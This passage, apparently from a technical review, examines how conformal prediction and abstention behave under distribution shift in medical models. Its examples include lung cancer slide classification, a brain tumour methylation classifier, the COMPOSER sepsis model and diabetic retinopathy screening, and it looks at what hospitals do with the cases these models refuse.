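The labels may have shifted too. The researchers called a tumour basal-like if its basal-like genes were more active than its classical ones, relative to the averages in the tumour's cohort. The same tumour could therefore get a different label in a different cohort. This is concept shift, and more source data would not correct it.

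Local calibration led the model to abstain on 61% of tumours at the 95% target. Some of these abstentions were probably unnecessary, because coverage was well above the target at every level. Tied scores could have caused the excess coverage, as the researchers had passed the probabilities through a step function that creates ties.

### Coverage when only the cell types' frequencies change

Label shift alone can lower coverage. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true label for 95% of cells of an easy type and 70% of cells of a hard type. If the hard type makes up 20% of cells, overall coverage is 90%. If the hard type makes up half of the cells, coverage falls to 82.5%, even though nothing has changed within either type.

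Corbetta and colleagues produced this effect with 15 cell types from the mouse gut. When calibration and test cells came from the same random split, coverage was 0.910 against a target of 0.90. When they drew the two groups with different cell-type frequencies, coverage fell to 0.878, and it averaged 0.864 over 100 repetitions.

Coverage can also rise, as it did to 0.934 with a calibration set that contained every cell type equally often. That satisfies the guarantee, but the prediction sets were larger than necessary, with up to nine cell types in one.

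### A lymphoma test in which coverage held

Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*. Their model assigns diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a common blood cancer, to one of three molecular subtypes. They tested it on 789 samples from a separate dataset. Gene activity in these samples differed significantly from that in the source data, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy. Coverage was about 96.7%, against a target of 95%.

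The model alone misclassified 129 samples. The conformal version flagged 112 of these as uncertain, leaving 17 errors with a single label. The paper also reports that the prediction sets missed the true subtype 26 times. Both counts can be right, because a flagged sample's set can also omit the true subtype. For example, if a tumour of the third subtype gets a set with only the first two, an expert will review it, but the true subtype won't be on the list. Nine misses of this kind plus the 17 unflagged errors would make 26, but the paper gives no breakdown, so this is only the most likely explanation. Its counts of sets with one, two and three labels add up to 784, and the other five samples may have had empty sets, which are also misses.

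Only 482 samples (61%) got a single label. Experts would have to review the other 307 to catch the 112 that the model had misclassified. The model had classified the remaining 195 correctly.

This shift barely affected the classifier. Its error rate was 16.25% on held-out source samples and 16.35% on the new dataset, and both datasets came from the same type of chip and the same kind of preserved tissue. Papangelou and colleagues therefore go too far in taking the result as proof that their classifier can generalise to data with a different distribution. The test shows that coverage can hold under a detectable but harmless shift, but it provides little evidence about harmful shifts.

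### TRUECAM

Some target inputs have no correct label among the model's classes, so no prediction set can contain one. TRUECAM, presented in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tries to remove such inputs first. It is designed to distinguish two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on stained slides. Its main version uses Inception-v3, an image network trained on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, to classify tiles, then averages the results for each patient.

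The first addition is SNGP, which makes uncertainty grow with distance from the source data. It raised accuracy per patient from 0.843 to 0.875.

The second removes ambiguous tiles. In training, every tile is labeled with its slide's diagnosis, even if it shows only normal tissue. TRUECAM groups the tiles' embeddings into three clusters and uses entropy to measure how mixed the diagnoses are in each. A cluster with 90% of its tiles from one cancer has an entropy of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an evenly split one. TRUECAM discards the most mixed cluster, which held two thirds of the training tiles, and trains a new model on the rest. It also ignores tiles from new slides that fall into that cluster.

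Removing these tiles improved accuracy by a further 2.8% on patients from the same archive and by 8.1% on patients from CPTAC. Removing the same number of random tiles lowered accuracy. A pathologist examined tiles from two slides, and the ambiguous ones showed inflamed normal lung, connective tissue or dead tissue.

The third part is a split conformal threshold, set with 100 patients. With a 95% target, it abstained on about 15 of the 89 test patients and reduced errors from 14 with the original network to fewer than 4. Coverage also held on CPTAC, but with a threshold set on 100 labelled CPTAC patients. This result supports local calibration but doesn't test whether a threshold set at one hospital works at another.

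The last part screens out out-of-distribution (OOD) slides. As OOD examples, Zhang and colleagues used 218 slides of non-cancerous lung tissue, which a laboratory might submit by mistake. For the main version, the score that detected them best was one minus the average top probability of a slide's tiles, with an AUROC of 0.960. In a mix of equal numbers of cancer and non-cancer slides, coverage without screening was 0.477 against a target of 0.95. A cut-off that caught 98% of the non-cancer slides raised coverage to 0.931 but also wrongly excluded 13.1% of the cancer slides.

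Both figures follow from simple arithmetic if every non-cancer slide that gets through counts as a miss. With 100 slides of each kind and no screening, the sets are right for 95 of 200, or 0.475. With screening, 87 cancer slides and 2 non-cancer slides remain, and the sets are right for 95% of the 87, or 0.93 of all 89. The conformal threshold was therefore working as intended on the cancer slides, and coverage fell because half of the slides had no right answer.

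Screening worked better with the pathology foundation models UNI (AUROC 0.983) and CONCH (0.993). The other parts helped these models less, with SNGP and tile removal together cutting their errors by only 8% to 10%. The screening results come from one kind of foreign slide, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a cut-off chosen in testing may miss unexpected kinds.

### Conformal risk control and the slides that get through

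TRUECAM uses conformal risk control to make up for the foreign slides that pass the screen. This method generalises the guarantee from misses to any loss that has a maximum $B$ and never rises as the sets grow. A setting $\lambda$ controls the size of the sets. As Corbetta and colleagues describe it, the user chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which the average loss on the calibration set, $\hat R_n(\lambda)$, satisfies

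$$\hat R_n(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{B-\alpha}{n}.$$

If each miss counts as a loss of 1, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and there are 100 calibration cases, the right-hand side is 0.0405, so the calibration set may contain at most four misses. The expected loss on a new case is then at most 0.05, again assuming exchangeability.

TRUECAM's calibration set has to include foreign slides. In the example, 2 of the 89 admitted slides are certain misses. To reach 95% coverage overall, the sets for the 87 cancer slides need 97.2% coverage, so more of them have to list both cancers. Zhang and colleagues found that screening and risk control together kept coverage close to 0.95 at every ratio of foreign to valid slides they tested, but led to more abstentions.

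This works only if the foreign slides in the calibration set match those the hospital receives, in both kind and proportion. If the hospital received five times as many non-cancer slides as expected from the calibration set, ten would get through instead of two, and coverage would fall to 0.87. If it instead received 100 slides of a different kind, such as tumours that had spread from the colon, and the screen missed 20 of them, coverage would be 0.79. Larger prediction sets cannot restore 95% coverage once non-cancer slides outnumber cancer slides by more than about 2.3 to 1, because the non-cancer slides that get through then make up over 5% of the total.

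Risk control also makes the sets larger for patients who do have one of the two cancers, so that the average error meets the target. A patient with non-cancerous tissue benefits only if the larger set happens to result in a pathologist reviewing the slide.

Corbetta and colleagues use the same method to attach a guarantee to broad labels such as "T cell". Their procedure moves up the tree of cell types, as in hierarchical abstention, but it uses the calibration set to choose the probability threshold, $\lambda$. Because some types have two parents in the tree, the procedure also includes the branches it has already passed, so that a higher $\lambda$ never gives a smaller set.

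On the mouse gut data, these sets had a coverage of 0.912 and contained 3.9 types on average, compared with 1.9 for ordinary conformal sets. They were also better at showing that a cell was unfamiliar. For two groups of cells missing from the training data, they listed all 15 types for 52% and 69% of cells, a clear sign that something is wrong, while ordinary sets never listed all 15.

### Matching the repair to the shift

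Each way of restoring coverage assumes something about what changed:

| What changed | Repair | What it needs from the target | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs (covariate shift) | Weight the calibration cases | Unlabelled cases | Source and target barely overlap |
| Frequency of labels (label shift) | A threshold for each class | Nothing | Too few calibration cases in a class |
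| Frequency of labels (label shift) | Resample the calibration cases | Unlabelled cases | The model misjudges the new frequencies |
| Meaning of labels, or several things at once | New calibration set | A random labelled sample | The data shift again |
| Data keep changing | Randomized expert review | Labels for part of every batch | Short runs and rare classes |
| Inputs with no right label | Screening and risk control | Realistic examples of such inputs | New kinds of input |

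For covariate shift, the user gives each calibration case a weight equal to how much more common such cases are in the target data:

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ is the source distribution and $q$ the target distribution. A classifier that tells the two datasets apart can estimate this ratio. The threshold becomes the score below which a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight lies, and the new case's own weight counts as lying above every score.

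Suppose a calibration set has 80 younger and 20 older patients, and the proportions are reversed at the new hospital. Each younger patient gets a weight of 0.25 and each older one a weight of 4, so the threshold depends mostly on the 20 older patients. A standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives 31, compared with 100 before weighting, a loss of about two thirds.

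Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, tried this on models transferred between American hospitals, with a 90% target. The three tasks were to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die, which of eight conditions the patient had, and how many more days the patient would stay.

| Task | Transfers below 90%, unweighted | Weighted | Average set size, unweighted | Weighted |
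|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death (2 labels) | 63% | 5% | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Conditions (8 labels) | 78% | 27% | 4.85 | 6.81 |
| Remaining stay (width in days) | 60% | 10% | 7.9 | 34.0 |

Weighting restored coverage for most transfers, but largely by making the prediction sets less informative. An average set size of 1.64 means that for at least 64% of patients, the set included both "will die" and "will survive". A 34-day range for the remaining intensive-care stay is of little use for planning beds.

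The likely reason is that the hospitals' data overlapped so little that a classifier could tell two hospitals apart with an average AUROC of 0.94. When a new patient resembles few source patients, that patient's own weight can exceed a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight, and the prediction set must then include every label. This is appropriate, since the source data contain little information about such a patient, but it means the method mostly abstains.

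Weighting also assumes that patients with the same measurements have the same risk everywhere. In the pancreatic cancer study, the weighted sets had exactly the same coverage as the unweighted ones at the 95% target.

The simplest remedy for label shift is to set a separate threshold for each class. Each class's guarantee then holds however common the class is, so the user doesn't need to know the new frequencies. For a 95% target, each class needs at least 19 calibration cases. A class with fewer has to go into every prediction set. Per-class thresholds also assume that cells of one type look the same in the source and target data. On the pancreas slide, error rates with per-class thresholds varied widely for the rare endocrine cells because the cells' appearance changed from region to region.

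Corbetta and colleagues instead resample the calibration set to match the mix of cell types in the target data. They split the target cells in half, use the model's predictions on one half to estimate how common each type is, and redraw the calibration cells in those proportions. They apply the resulting threshold to the other half, then repeat the process with the halves swapped. This raised average coverage in their label-shift test from 0.864 to 0.888, close to the intended 0.90.

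In a more realistic test, they predicted eight subtypes of B cell in one COVID-19 patient from the cells of others. Coverage, again with a target of 0.90, was 0.948 before resampling and 0.930 after. Using the patient's true cell-type frequencies would have given 0.918. The method does not correct batch effects, so the user has to remove them first. It also can't resample a cell type that is missing from the calibration set.

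If a user doesn't know what has changed, the safest choice is a new calibration set of labelled cases from the target data. This restores the guarantee even under concept shift, as long as those cases are a random sample of the cases to come. It restored coverage for the pancreatic cancer predictions, but it did not improve the model's ability to tell the subtypes apart.

### Buying labels with randomized expert review

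A single new calibration set goes out of date if the data keep changing. On a tissue slide, this can happen within an hour's work, as a pathologist moves from one region to the next. Zhang, Huang and Jin's method, CARED, therefore collects a few new labels in every batch by having an expert review a random 10% of the cells. Each remaining cell is labeled automatically if its prediction set contains only one label, or if the set is empty, in which case it gets the most probable type. Cells with larger sets go to the expert, along with the set as a list of candidates.

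The reviewed cells adjust the error level for the next batch. For each cell type, with a step size $\gamma$,

$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \alpha_{\text{old}} + \gamma \sum_{\text{reviewed}} (\alpha - \text{miss}),$$

where a miss counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Suppose the target error is 10%, the step size is 0.01, and the sets missed 3 of 10 reviewed cells. The level changes by $0.01 \times (1 - 3) = -0.02$, from 0.10 to 0.08, and the next sets are larger.

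No assumption about the data is necessary for this to work in the long run. Adding up all the changes over $N$ reviewed cells with $M$ misses gives

$$\frac{M}{N} = \alpha - \frac{\alpha_{\text{end}} - \alpha_{\text{start}}}{\gamma N}.$$

The level stays within or close to the range from 0 to 1. When it is below 0, every set includes the cell type, so misses for that type stop and the level rises. When it is above 1, no set includes the type, so every cell of that type is a miss and the level falls. The last term therefore shrinks as $N$ grows, and the miss rate approaches $\alpha$. Because the expert's cells are a random sample of each batch, the same holds for the unreviewed cells.

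Zhang, Huang and Jin tested CARED on slides of pancreas, lung and ovary with 61,000 to 151,000 cells each. The overall miss rate approached the 10% target on all three, and up to 70% of cells on the lung slide needed no expert. But almost no endocrine cells in the pancreas got an automatic label, because the underlying model was unreliable for them.

The 10% limit applies to all unreviewed cells of a type, including those that went back to the expert. If 70% of all cells get automatic labels, as many as 13% of those labels could be wrong without exceeding the limit. If a type rarely gets an automatic label, all of its automatic labels could be wrong. A laboratory that will use the automatic labels directly should therefore check a random sample of them separately.

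These three tests used labels derived from gene activity in place of an expert's answers, so they leave out human mistakes. The researchers also ran CARED on 1,374 colon cells that one trained annotator had labelled over 37 rounds, in an order the annotator chose. The miss rate stayed close to 10%, but the method used only about 137 of the annotator's labels, roughly four per round, which is too few to conclude much about any single cell type.

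## What happens to refused cases in hospitals

When a model abstains in a hospital, the patient still needs a diagnosis or a decision about treatment. The wait depends on what staff receive instead of an answer and on whether anyone has time for the case. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a brain tumour classifier that Heidelberg University Hospital has used in routine diagnosis since 2015 and that other hospitals have since adopted.

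### A brain tumour classifier with 91 classes

The classifier's input is DNA methylation, the pattern of small chemical groups on a cell's DNA that helps control which genes the cell uses. Each type of brain tumour has a characteristic pattern, partly left over from the kind of cell it grew from. A laboratory extracts DNA from the tumour and uses a chip to measure what share of the DNA copies carries the chemical group at each of several hundred thousand sites.

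*Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* (Capper, Stichel and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Heidelberg team turns these measurements into a diagnosis. The team's classifier is a random forest that uses 10,000 of the sites. It scores 82 tumour classes and 9 classes of non-tumour tissue, and the 91 scores add up to 1.

Capper and colleagues proposed a threshold of 0.9 as a compromise between 0.84, where the Youden index peaked, and 0.96, where specificity alone peaked. The Youden index is sensitivity (here, the share of right answers that pass the threshold) plus specificity (the share of wrong answers that it stops) minus one. They acknowledge that many medical tests use this index, and Wenger and Carén (2022), in *Methylation Profiling in Diffuse Gliomas*, note that studies of hospital samples have often used 0.84. If the scores are well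 calibrated, Chow's rule gives 0.9 when assigning a wrong class is ten times as harmful as doing further tests, and 0.84 when it is about six times as harmful.

Both 0.84 and 0.96 come from reference tumours with unambiguous diagnoses. Hospitals also send in difficult tumours, for which the best threshold may be different. The Heidelberg team therefore doesn't treat every score below 0.9 as a refusal. For samples with plenty of tumour cells, it reads the highest score roughly like this:

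| Highest score | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | Accepts the class |
| 0.84–0.9 | Usually accepts it, if no other finding strongly contradicts it |
| 0.5–0.84 | Treats it as a hint and looks for more evidence |
| 0.3–0.5 | Generally discards it |
| Below 0.3 | Gets no class in the standard report |

For example, if a sample scores 0.75 for a tumour type that often has a mutation in the gene *BRAF*, the team sequences that gene. The team may also accept a lower score when the sample contains few tumour cells.

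The classifier adds up the scores of closely related classes, much as in hierarchical abstention. In an example from Capper and colleagues, a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, scores 0.6 for one subclass and 0.2, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 for five others. No single score reaches the required 0.9, but they total 0.93, so the classifier answers "glioblastoma". Naming the subclass as well requires a score of only 0.5, a cut-off the team chose arbitrarily.

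When every score is below 0.3, the probability is spread over at least four classes, because three such scores can't add up to 1. The scores don't show why no class stands out. The tumour may belong to a type that the classifier doesn't include. One unclassifiable sample at Heidelberg was probably a cancer that had spread to the brain from another organ. In other cases, the sample may contain too few tumour cells or too little usable DNA.

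### How often the classifier refuses

Three studies applied version 11b4 of the classifier to different kinds of patients. *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* (Drexler, Brembach and colleagues, 2024) covered four years of routine testing in Hamburg. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* (Schepke, Löfgren and colleagues, 2022) covered tumours from children across Sweden. *Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches* (Weber, Hench and colleagues, 2026) covered needle biopsies from Frankfurt that averaged one cubic millimetre.

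| Samples | Number | 0.84 or more | 0.3–0.84 | Below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, routine testing | 1,481 | 82.5% | 12.9% | 4.6% |
| Sweden, children | 240 | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| Frankfurt, small biopsies | 232 | 61.6% | 28.9% | 9.5% |

Only 56% of the Frankfurt biopsies scored above 0.9. In the Swedish study, 78% scored above a lower threshold of 0.84, so comparing the two figures directly exaggerates the difference. At the same threshold, the gap is about 16 percentage points, which is still large.

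The amount of DNA explains little of the gap. Samples with less than the recommended 250 nanograms scored below 0.3 about as often (9.8%) as samples with more (8.5%), although three of the five Frankfurt samples with no measurable DNA did too. Surgeons tend to take a needle biopsy when they can't safely remove the tumour, often because it has spread through healthy brain, so these samples may contain more normal tissue.

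The Swedish study gives the best evidence of how accurate the accepted answers are. The classifier's answer agreed with the original diagnosis in 165 of the 187 tumours that scored at least 0.84. It contradicted the diagnosis in 14, and a neuropathologist who knew neither result agreed with the classifier every time. In the other 8, or 4% of the accepted answers, the class was unhelpful or misleading. The neuropathologist did not re-examine tumours on which the classifier and the original report agreed, so any errors the two shared would have gone undetected.

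The study also left out ten children with germ cell tumours, because the classifier has no class for them. The classifier should refuse such tumours, but as with the alpha cells, a wrong class could still have scored highly. The study doesn't show whether the classifier would have refused them.

### Why unclassified patients waited longer

In Hamburg, a tumour board (a meeting of specialists) decides on each patient's treatment. The median time from surgery to that decision was 17 days for the 69 patients whose tumours scored below 0.3, and 9 days for patients with scores between 0.3 and 0.84. The board also discussed the patients with scores below 0.3 more often.

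Both groups fall short of the usual threshold, so the eight extra days don't measure the effect of refusal as such. They measure the difference between a report that names a likely class with a low score and a report that names none. Figures for glioblastoma, which include patients with accepted scores, point the same way:

| Highest score | Median days from surgery to further treatment | Median survival |
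|---|---|---|
| 0.84 or more | 29 | 16 months |
| 0.3–0.84 | 28 | 18 months |
| Below 0.3 | 38.5 | 12 months |

Patients with a score in the middle range began radiotherapy or chemotherapy just as quickly as those with an accepted class. A tentative result that a pathologist can check under the microscope may therefore be enough to keep treatment on schedule.

Refusal may not explain the difference in the last row, because the patients also differed in other ways. Samples that scored below 0.3 contained a smaller share of tumour cells, and more of them came from tumours that had returned after radiotherapy. Normal cells dilute the methylation pattern. If a site carries the chemical group in 90% of tumour DNA and 10% of normal DNA, it will read 0.66 in a sample that is 70% tumour and 0.34 in one that is 30% tumour. A shortage of tumour cells also makes a sample hard to judge under a microscope,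 so these patients might have waited longer even if the hospital had never used the classifier.

The difference in survival is even harder to attribute to refusal. Of the 22 unclassified glioblastomas, 5 had already come back after treatment, and such patients usually survive for less time. The study did not adjust for earlier treatment or tumour content when it compared the groups. The evidence that Drexler and colleagues cite suggests that delay may shorten survival when treatment starts more than eight weeks after surgery. The median wait was 38.5 days, or five and a half weeks, so delay is unlikely to explain a difference of several months.

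A better comparison would be between patients who scored just above and just below 0.3, matched by tumour content, age and earlier radiotherapy. The two groups should be nearly alike, except that only one group's reports name a class. Only 69 patients scored below 0.3, so one hospital would struggle to do this alone.

Drexler and colleagues recommend planning further treatment early when the surgeon's and pathologist's findings already suggest glioblastoma. They also plotted 23 unclassified gliomas (the group of tumours that includes glioblastoma) on a map of reference samples. Five lay mainly among samples of normal tissue, which suggests the laboratory should test another piece of the tumour. The rest lay near a known tumour type, which could guide the choice of further tests.

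### Newer versions and other measuring platforms

Some refusals disappear when the classifier is trained on more tumour types. The original used about 2,800 reference profiles, while the expanded version has 184 subclasses based on 7,495 profiles, according to *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas* (2026). Drexler and colleagues ran their 69 unclassified tumours through version 12.8, and 46 of them got a class. Only 6 reached a score of 0.84, so for most of these patients the update provided only a tentative classification.

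Newer versions also give answers at four levels, from a broad superfamily down to a subclass. Wenger and Carén report that version 12.5 used a threshold of 0.9 at every level, where the threshold for subclasses had been 0.5. Advice on reading the scores has also become stricter. *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis* (Al Sharie, Sawaftah and colleagues, 2025) describes recommendations from the expert group cIMPACT-NOW, which endorses 0.9 as the general benchmark for a confident match. Under current practice, a score between 0.5 and 0.9 supports only the broader family, and a lower score generally counts as unclassifiable. The expert group nevertheless treats the scores as a continuum, so a score just under the threshold can support a diagnosis that other findings also favour.

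A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also states the classifier's version and threshold. Rules also differ between classifiers. The US National Cancer Institute's classifier typically requires a score of at least 0.85 for the superfamily and 0.9 for the class. If only the superfamily score is high enough, the laboratory reports the superfamily alone.

The measuring platform has also changed. Version 11b4 could handle two generations of chip because its developers chose 10,000 sites that both measure. Laboratories now also use a third generation, with about 935,000 sites, and methods such as nanopore sequencing that measure methylation directly while sequencing the DNA. Nanopore sequencing can give a result in under 48 hours, compared with three to seven days for a chip. Al Sharie and colleagues describe a version of the classifier, called MNP-Flex, that accepts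 data from different chips and from sequencing. They consider its class assignments reliable but warn that nanopore results vary in accuracy and that laboratories need to validate the method locally.

A new platform is a new batch, so a threshold of 0.9 may not give the same error rate on it. A laboratory can check this by measuring the same tumours on the old and new platforms, then comparing how many the model refuses on each and how often the accepted classes disagree.

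### How COMPOSER refuses to predict sepsis

A tumour sample usually gets one classification, but a sepsis model makes a new prediction for each patient every hour. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) introduces COMPOSER, a model of this kind that can decline to predict. The researchers tested it on data from 515,720 patients in emergency departments and intensive-care units at two American university hospitals.

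COMPOSER first reduces the influence of old measurements. It multiplies each value by a weight that depends on $\delta$, the hours since staff took the measurement:

$$f(\delta) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\alpha^2 \delta/24}}.$$

The network learns a separate $\alpha$ for each variable during training. If $\alpha$ is 1, a fresh value has a weight of 1, a day-old value 0.54 and a two-day-old value 0.24. This weighting lets the network account for a value's age without learning how often a particular hospital orders tests, a pattern that would not transfer to another hospital.

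A network then turns the weighted values into an embedding, and COMPOSER compares it with two reference sets of familiar cases. One contains hours from patients who were about to develop sepsis, the other hours from patients who were not. For each embedding $h_i$, the model adds up its cosine similarity to the others in the set and reverses the sign:

$$\eta_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert\,\lVert h_j \rVert}.$$

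A high $\eta$ means an unusual case. For each reference set, the new hour's p-value is the share of cases that are at least as unusual as it is. If both p-values are 0.05 or less, COMPOSER marks the hour as indeterminate and gives no risk estimate. For example, if each set has 200 cases, and only 5 septic and 6 non-septic cases are at least as unusual as the new one, the p-values are 0.025 and 0.03, and the model refuses. If 20 of the septic cases were at least as unusual, that p-value would be 0.1 and the model would make a prediction. The ranking step comes from conformal prediction, but COMPOSER uses the ranks to detect unfamiliar inputs instead of building prediction sets.

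If hospital data matched the reference sets, the model would refuse at most about 5% of hours. It refused far more:

| Unit | Hours without sepsis refused | Hours leading up to sepsis refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

Across all six patient groups, the model refused roughly 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic ones. These rates are high partly by design, because the researchers chose reference cases by how much data was missing and how well the network predicted them, which made the reference sets cleaner than ordinary records. They also picked the cut-offs for this choice using a score that penalised missed sepsis more than false alarms, which helps explain why the model refused septic hours less often.

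Because COMPOSER runs again every hour, a refusal may last only until the next blood test. In the median group of patients, it gave no prediction at any relevant hour for only 1.1% of those who developed sepsis.

### Whether refusal caused the fall in false alarms

At the second hospital, which had contributed no patients to the training set, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care. An ordinary network with the same input variables gave 0.296. In a 20-bed unit, that is a drop from about six false alarms an hour to fewer than one. In the emergency department, the rate fell by 78%.

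The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusal, because the ordinary network also lacked other parts of COMPOSER, such as its weighting of old measurements. In intensive care, the share of non-septic hours that set off an alarm fell by 23.7 percentage points, from 33% to 9.3%. COMPOSER refused at most 27.8% of such hours. Refusal could therefore explain the whole fall only if the ordinary network would have raised an alarm in at least 85% of the refused hours, which is possible but seems unlikely. Running COMPOSER with its refusal step switched off would show how much of the fall was due to refusal.

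The reported 85% fall in false alarms is also hard to reconcile with the share of alarms that were right, which was 23.0% for the ordinary network and 24.3% for COMPOSER. Together, these figures imply that true alarms fell by about 84%, yet COMPOSER still detected 79% of septic hours. The researchers may have counted repeated alarms differently for the two measures, since they silenced the model for six hours after each alarm in some calculations.

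### What the deployment in San Diego can show

COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments at UC San Diego on December 7, 2022. When a patient's risk passed a threshold, the nurse who opened the record saw an alert with the main reasons for it. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before that date with 1,152 from the five months after it.

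After COMPOSER was launched, in-hospital mortality was 9.5%. A statistical model fitted to the earlier months predicted 11.4% without COMPOSER (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to 22 fewer deaths than predicted. Staff also completed the recommended set of early treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

The mortality result depends heavily on the prediction. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was 0.8 points, which is within chance variation for groups of this size. The other 1.1 points come from the model's forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible, because the five months included winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. But both departments switched on the alert, so the study had no patients without the alert from the same months to check the forecast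 against. Mortality fell significantly at one hospital but not the other.

The design can show almost nothing about abstention itself, because the launch introduced the alert, the nurse training and the refusal step together, and no patients had COMPOSER without refusal. The analysis also covered only patients with sepsis, while most of the hours that COMPOSER refuses come from patients without it. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the alert's effects on those patients, such as unnecessary antibiotics. A hospital could measure the value of abstention by switching the refusal step on and off in randomly chosen weeks and comparing false alarms, missed sepsis and time to treatment.

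The study does show that the alerts were manageable, at 235 a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses said they would notify a doctor at once in about 55% of cases, and closed only 5.9% of alerts without responding. One aim of refusing unfamiliar cases was to keep the number of alerts low, although the choice of threshold also affects that number.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, a later system from the same group that gives some uncertain cases a second automated review. It raises an alarm directly when the risk score is 0.75 or more. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, a language model extracts signs and symptoms from the doctors' and nurses' notes, and a separate calculation ranks the possible diagnoses. The system then raises an alarm only if severe sepsis is among the top five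 diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

On 754 emergency visits in 2024, both versions detected 70.8% of sepsis cases, but the share of alarms that were correct rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. Two doctors reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so some false alarms might still have been useful. But the second review is for scores near the alarm threshold. It can't resolve an hour that COMPOSER refuses as unfamiliar, because that hour has no score.

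### Ungradable photographs in Thailand

A refusal can also mean that the patient has to travel, as Google found with a system that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. Before the clinics had the system, nurses took the photographs, made a first assessment and sent the photographs to an eye doctor elsewhere. Some nurses assessed the photographs better than others.

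The system was meant to give a result while the patient was still at the clinic, but it rejected photographs with blurs or dark areas as ungradable. Lighting varied between clinics, and some nurses worked in rooms poorly suited to photography. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) puts the share of rejected images in Thailand at 8% to 39%.

At first, the study referred every patient with an ungradable photograph to an eye doctor. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* describes the burden on people who could not easily take another day off work or travel again. The researchers then changed the referral rule, but not the model or its threshold. According to Beede (2020) in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, eye specialists began to review the ungradable photographs together with the patients' medical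 records, and referred only the patients who needed it.

Ignoring ungradable photographs would be dangerous, because about half of patients with such photographs have significant eye disease, according to evidence cited in *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019). The same paper found that individual human readers called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. There is therefore no agreed standard for which images a model should refuse.

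The photographer seems to matter as much as the reader. In an American study reported by MDedge, 42.5% of photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% of those taken by trained photographers in specialist clinics. Some of the difference may come from the patients, but training staff and darkening the room could help many clinics more than a better model would. A nurse can also retake a blurred photograph on the spot, which costs far less than a referral.

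### Who reviews the refused cases

In these examples, a refused case goes to very different places:

| System | Reason for refusal | Who or what deals with the case | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour classifier | No class scores high enough | Pathologists and the tumour board | 17.6% below 0.84 in Hamburg |
| COMPOSER | Unfamiliar patient data | Ordinary care, with a new attempt an hour later | About 20% of non-septic hours |
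| Eye screening | Poor photograph | Eye specialist | 8–39% of images |

COMPOSER shows why sending every refusal to a person is sometimes impossible. In a 20-bed intensive-care unit, a refusal rate of 25% would give staff five patients to review every hour, or 120 reviews a day. Few would be worth the effort, because the refusal rates above imply that only about 2% of refused hours at the first hospital were septic, compared with about 4% of all intensive-care hours in the test set. Ordinary care is therefore a reasonable fallback, provided that staff don't mistake the missing alert for reassurance. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how a nurse should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low risk. They suggest sorting refusals by cause, so that missing data, for example, could prompt a new blood test.

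Hospitals have more fallbacks for models that predict antibiotic resistance. When such a model is too uncertain, *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* (2026) recommends growing the bacteria with the drug in a laboratory or asking an infectious disease specialist. If the patient could die while waiting, doctors should start a broad-spectrum antibiotic, which works against many kinds of bacteria.

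A small rise in refusals can cause a long wait if reviewers are already near capacity. Suppose a clinic photographs 180 patients a day and a specialist can review 40 refused cases a day. At a refusal rate of 20%, 36 cases arrive each day and the specialist keeps up. At 25%, 45 arrive, and the backlog grows by five a day. After 20 working days, 100 people are waiting, and a new case waits two and a half days for review. A hospital should plan for the refusal rate on its own data, which may be much higher than in the developer's tests.

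Early deployments often need more review than this. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a Thai study of 7,651 patients, the system gave results immediately, but retina specialists still looked at every image as a precaution. This full review saves the specialists no time during the study, but it can reveal confident errors that a review of refused cases alone would miss.

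### The refusal rate as an alarm

Shashikumar and colleagues propose tracking the share of indeterminate cases every week or month, and treating a rise as a reason to update the model. This needs no labels, so it can give a warning long before anyone knows which predictions were wrong. A simple version sets an upper limit three standard deviations above the usual rate $r$, for $n$ cases in each period:

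$$r + 3\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}.$$

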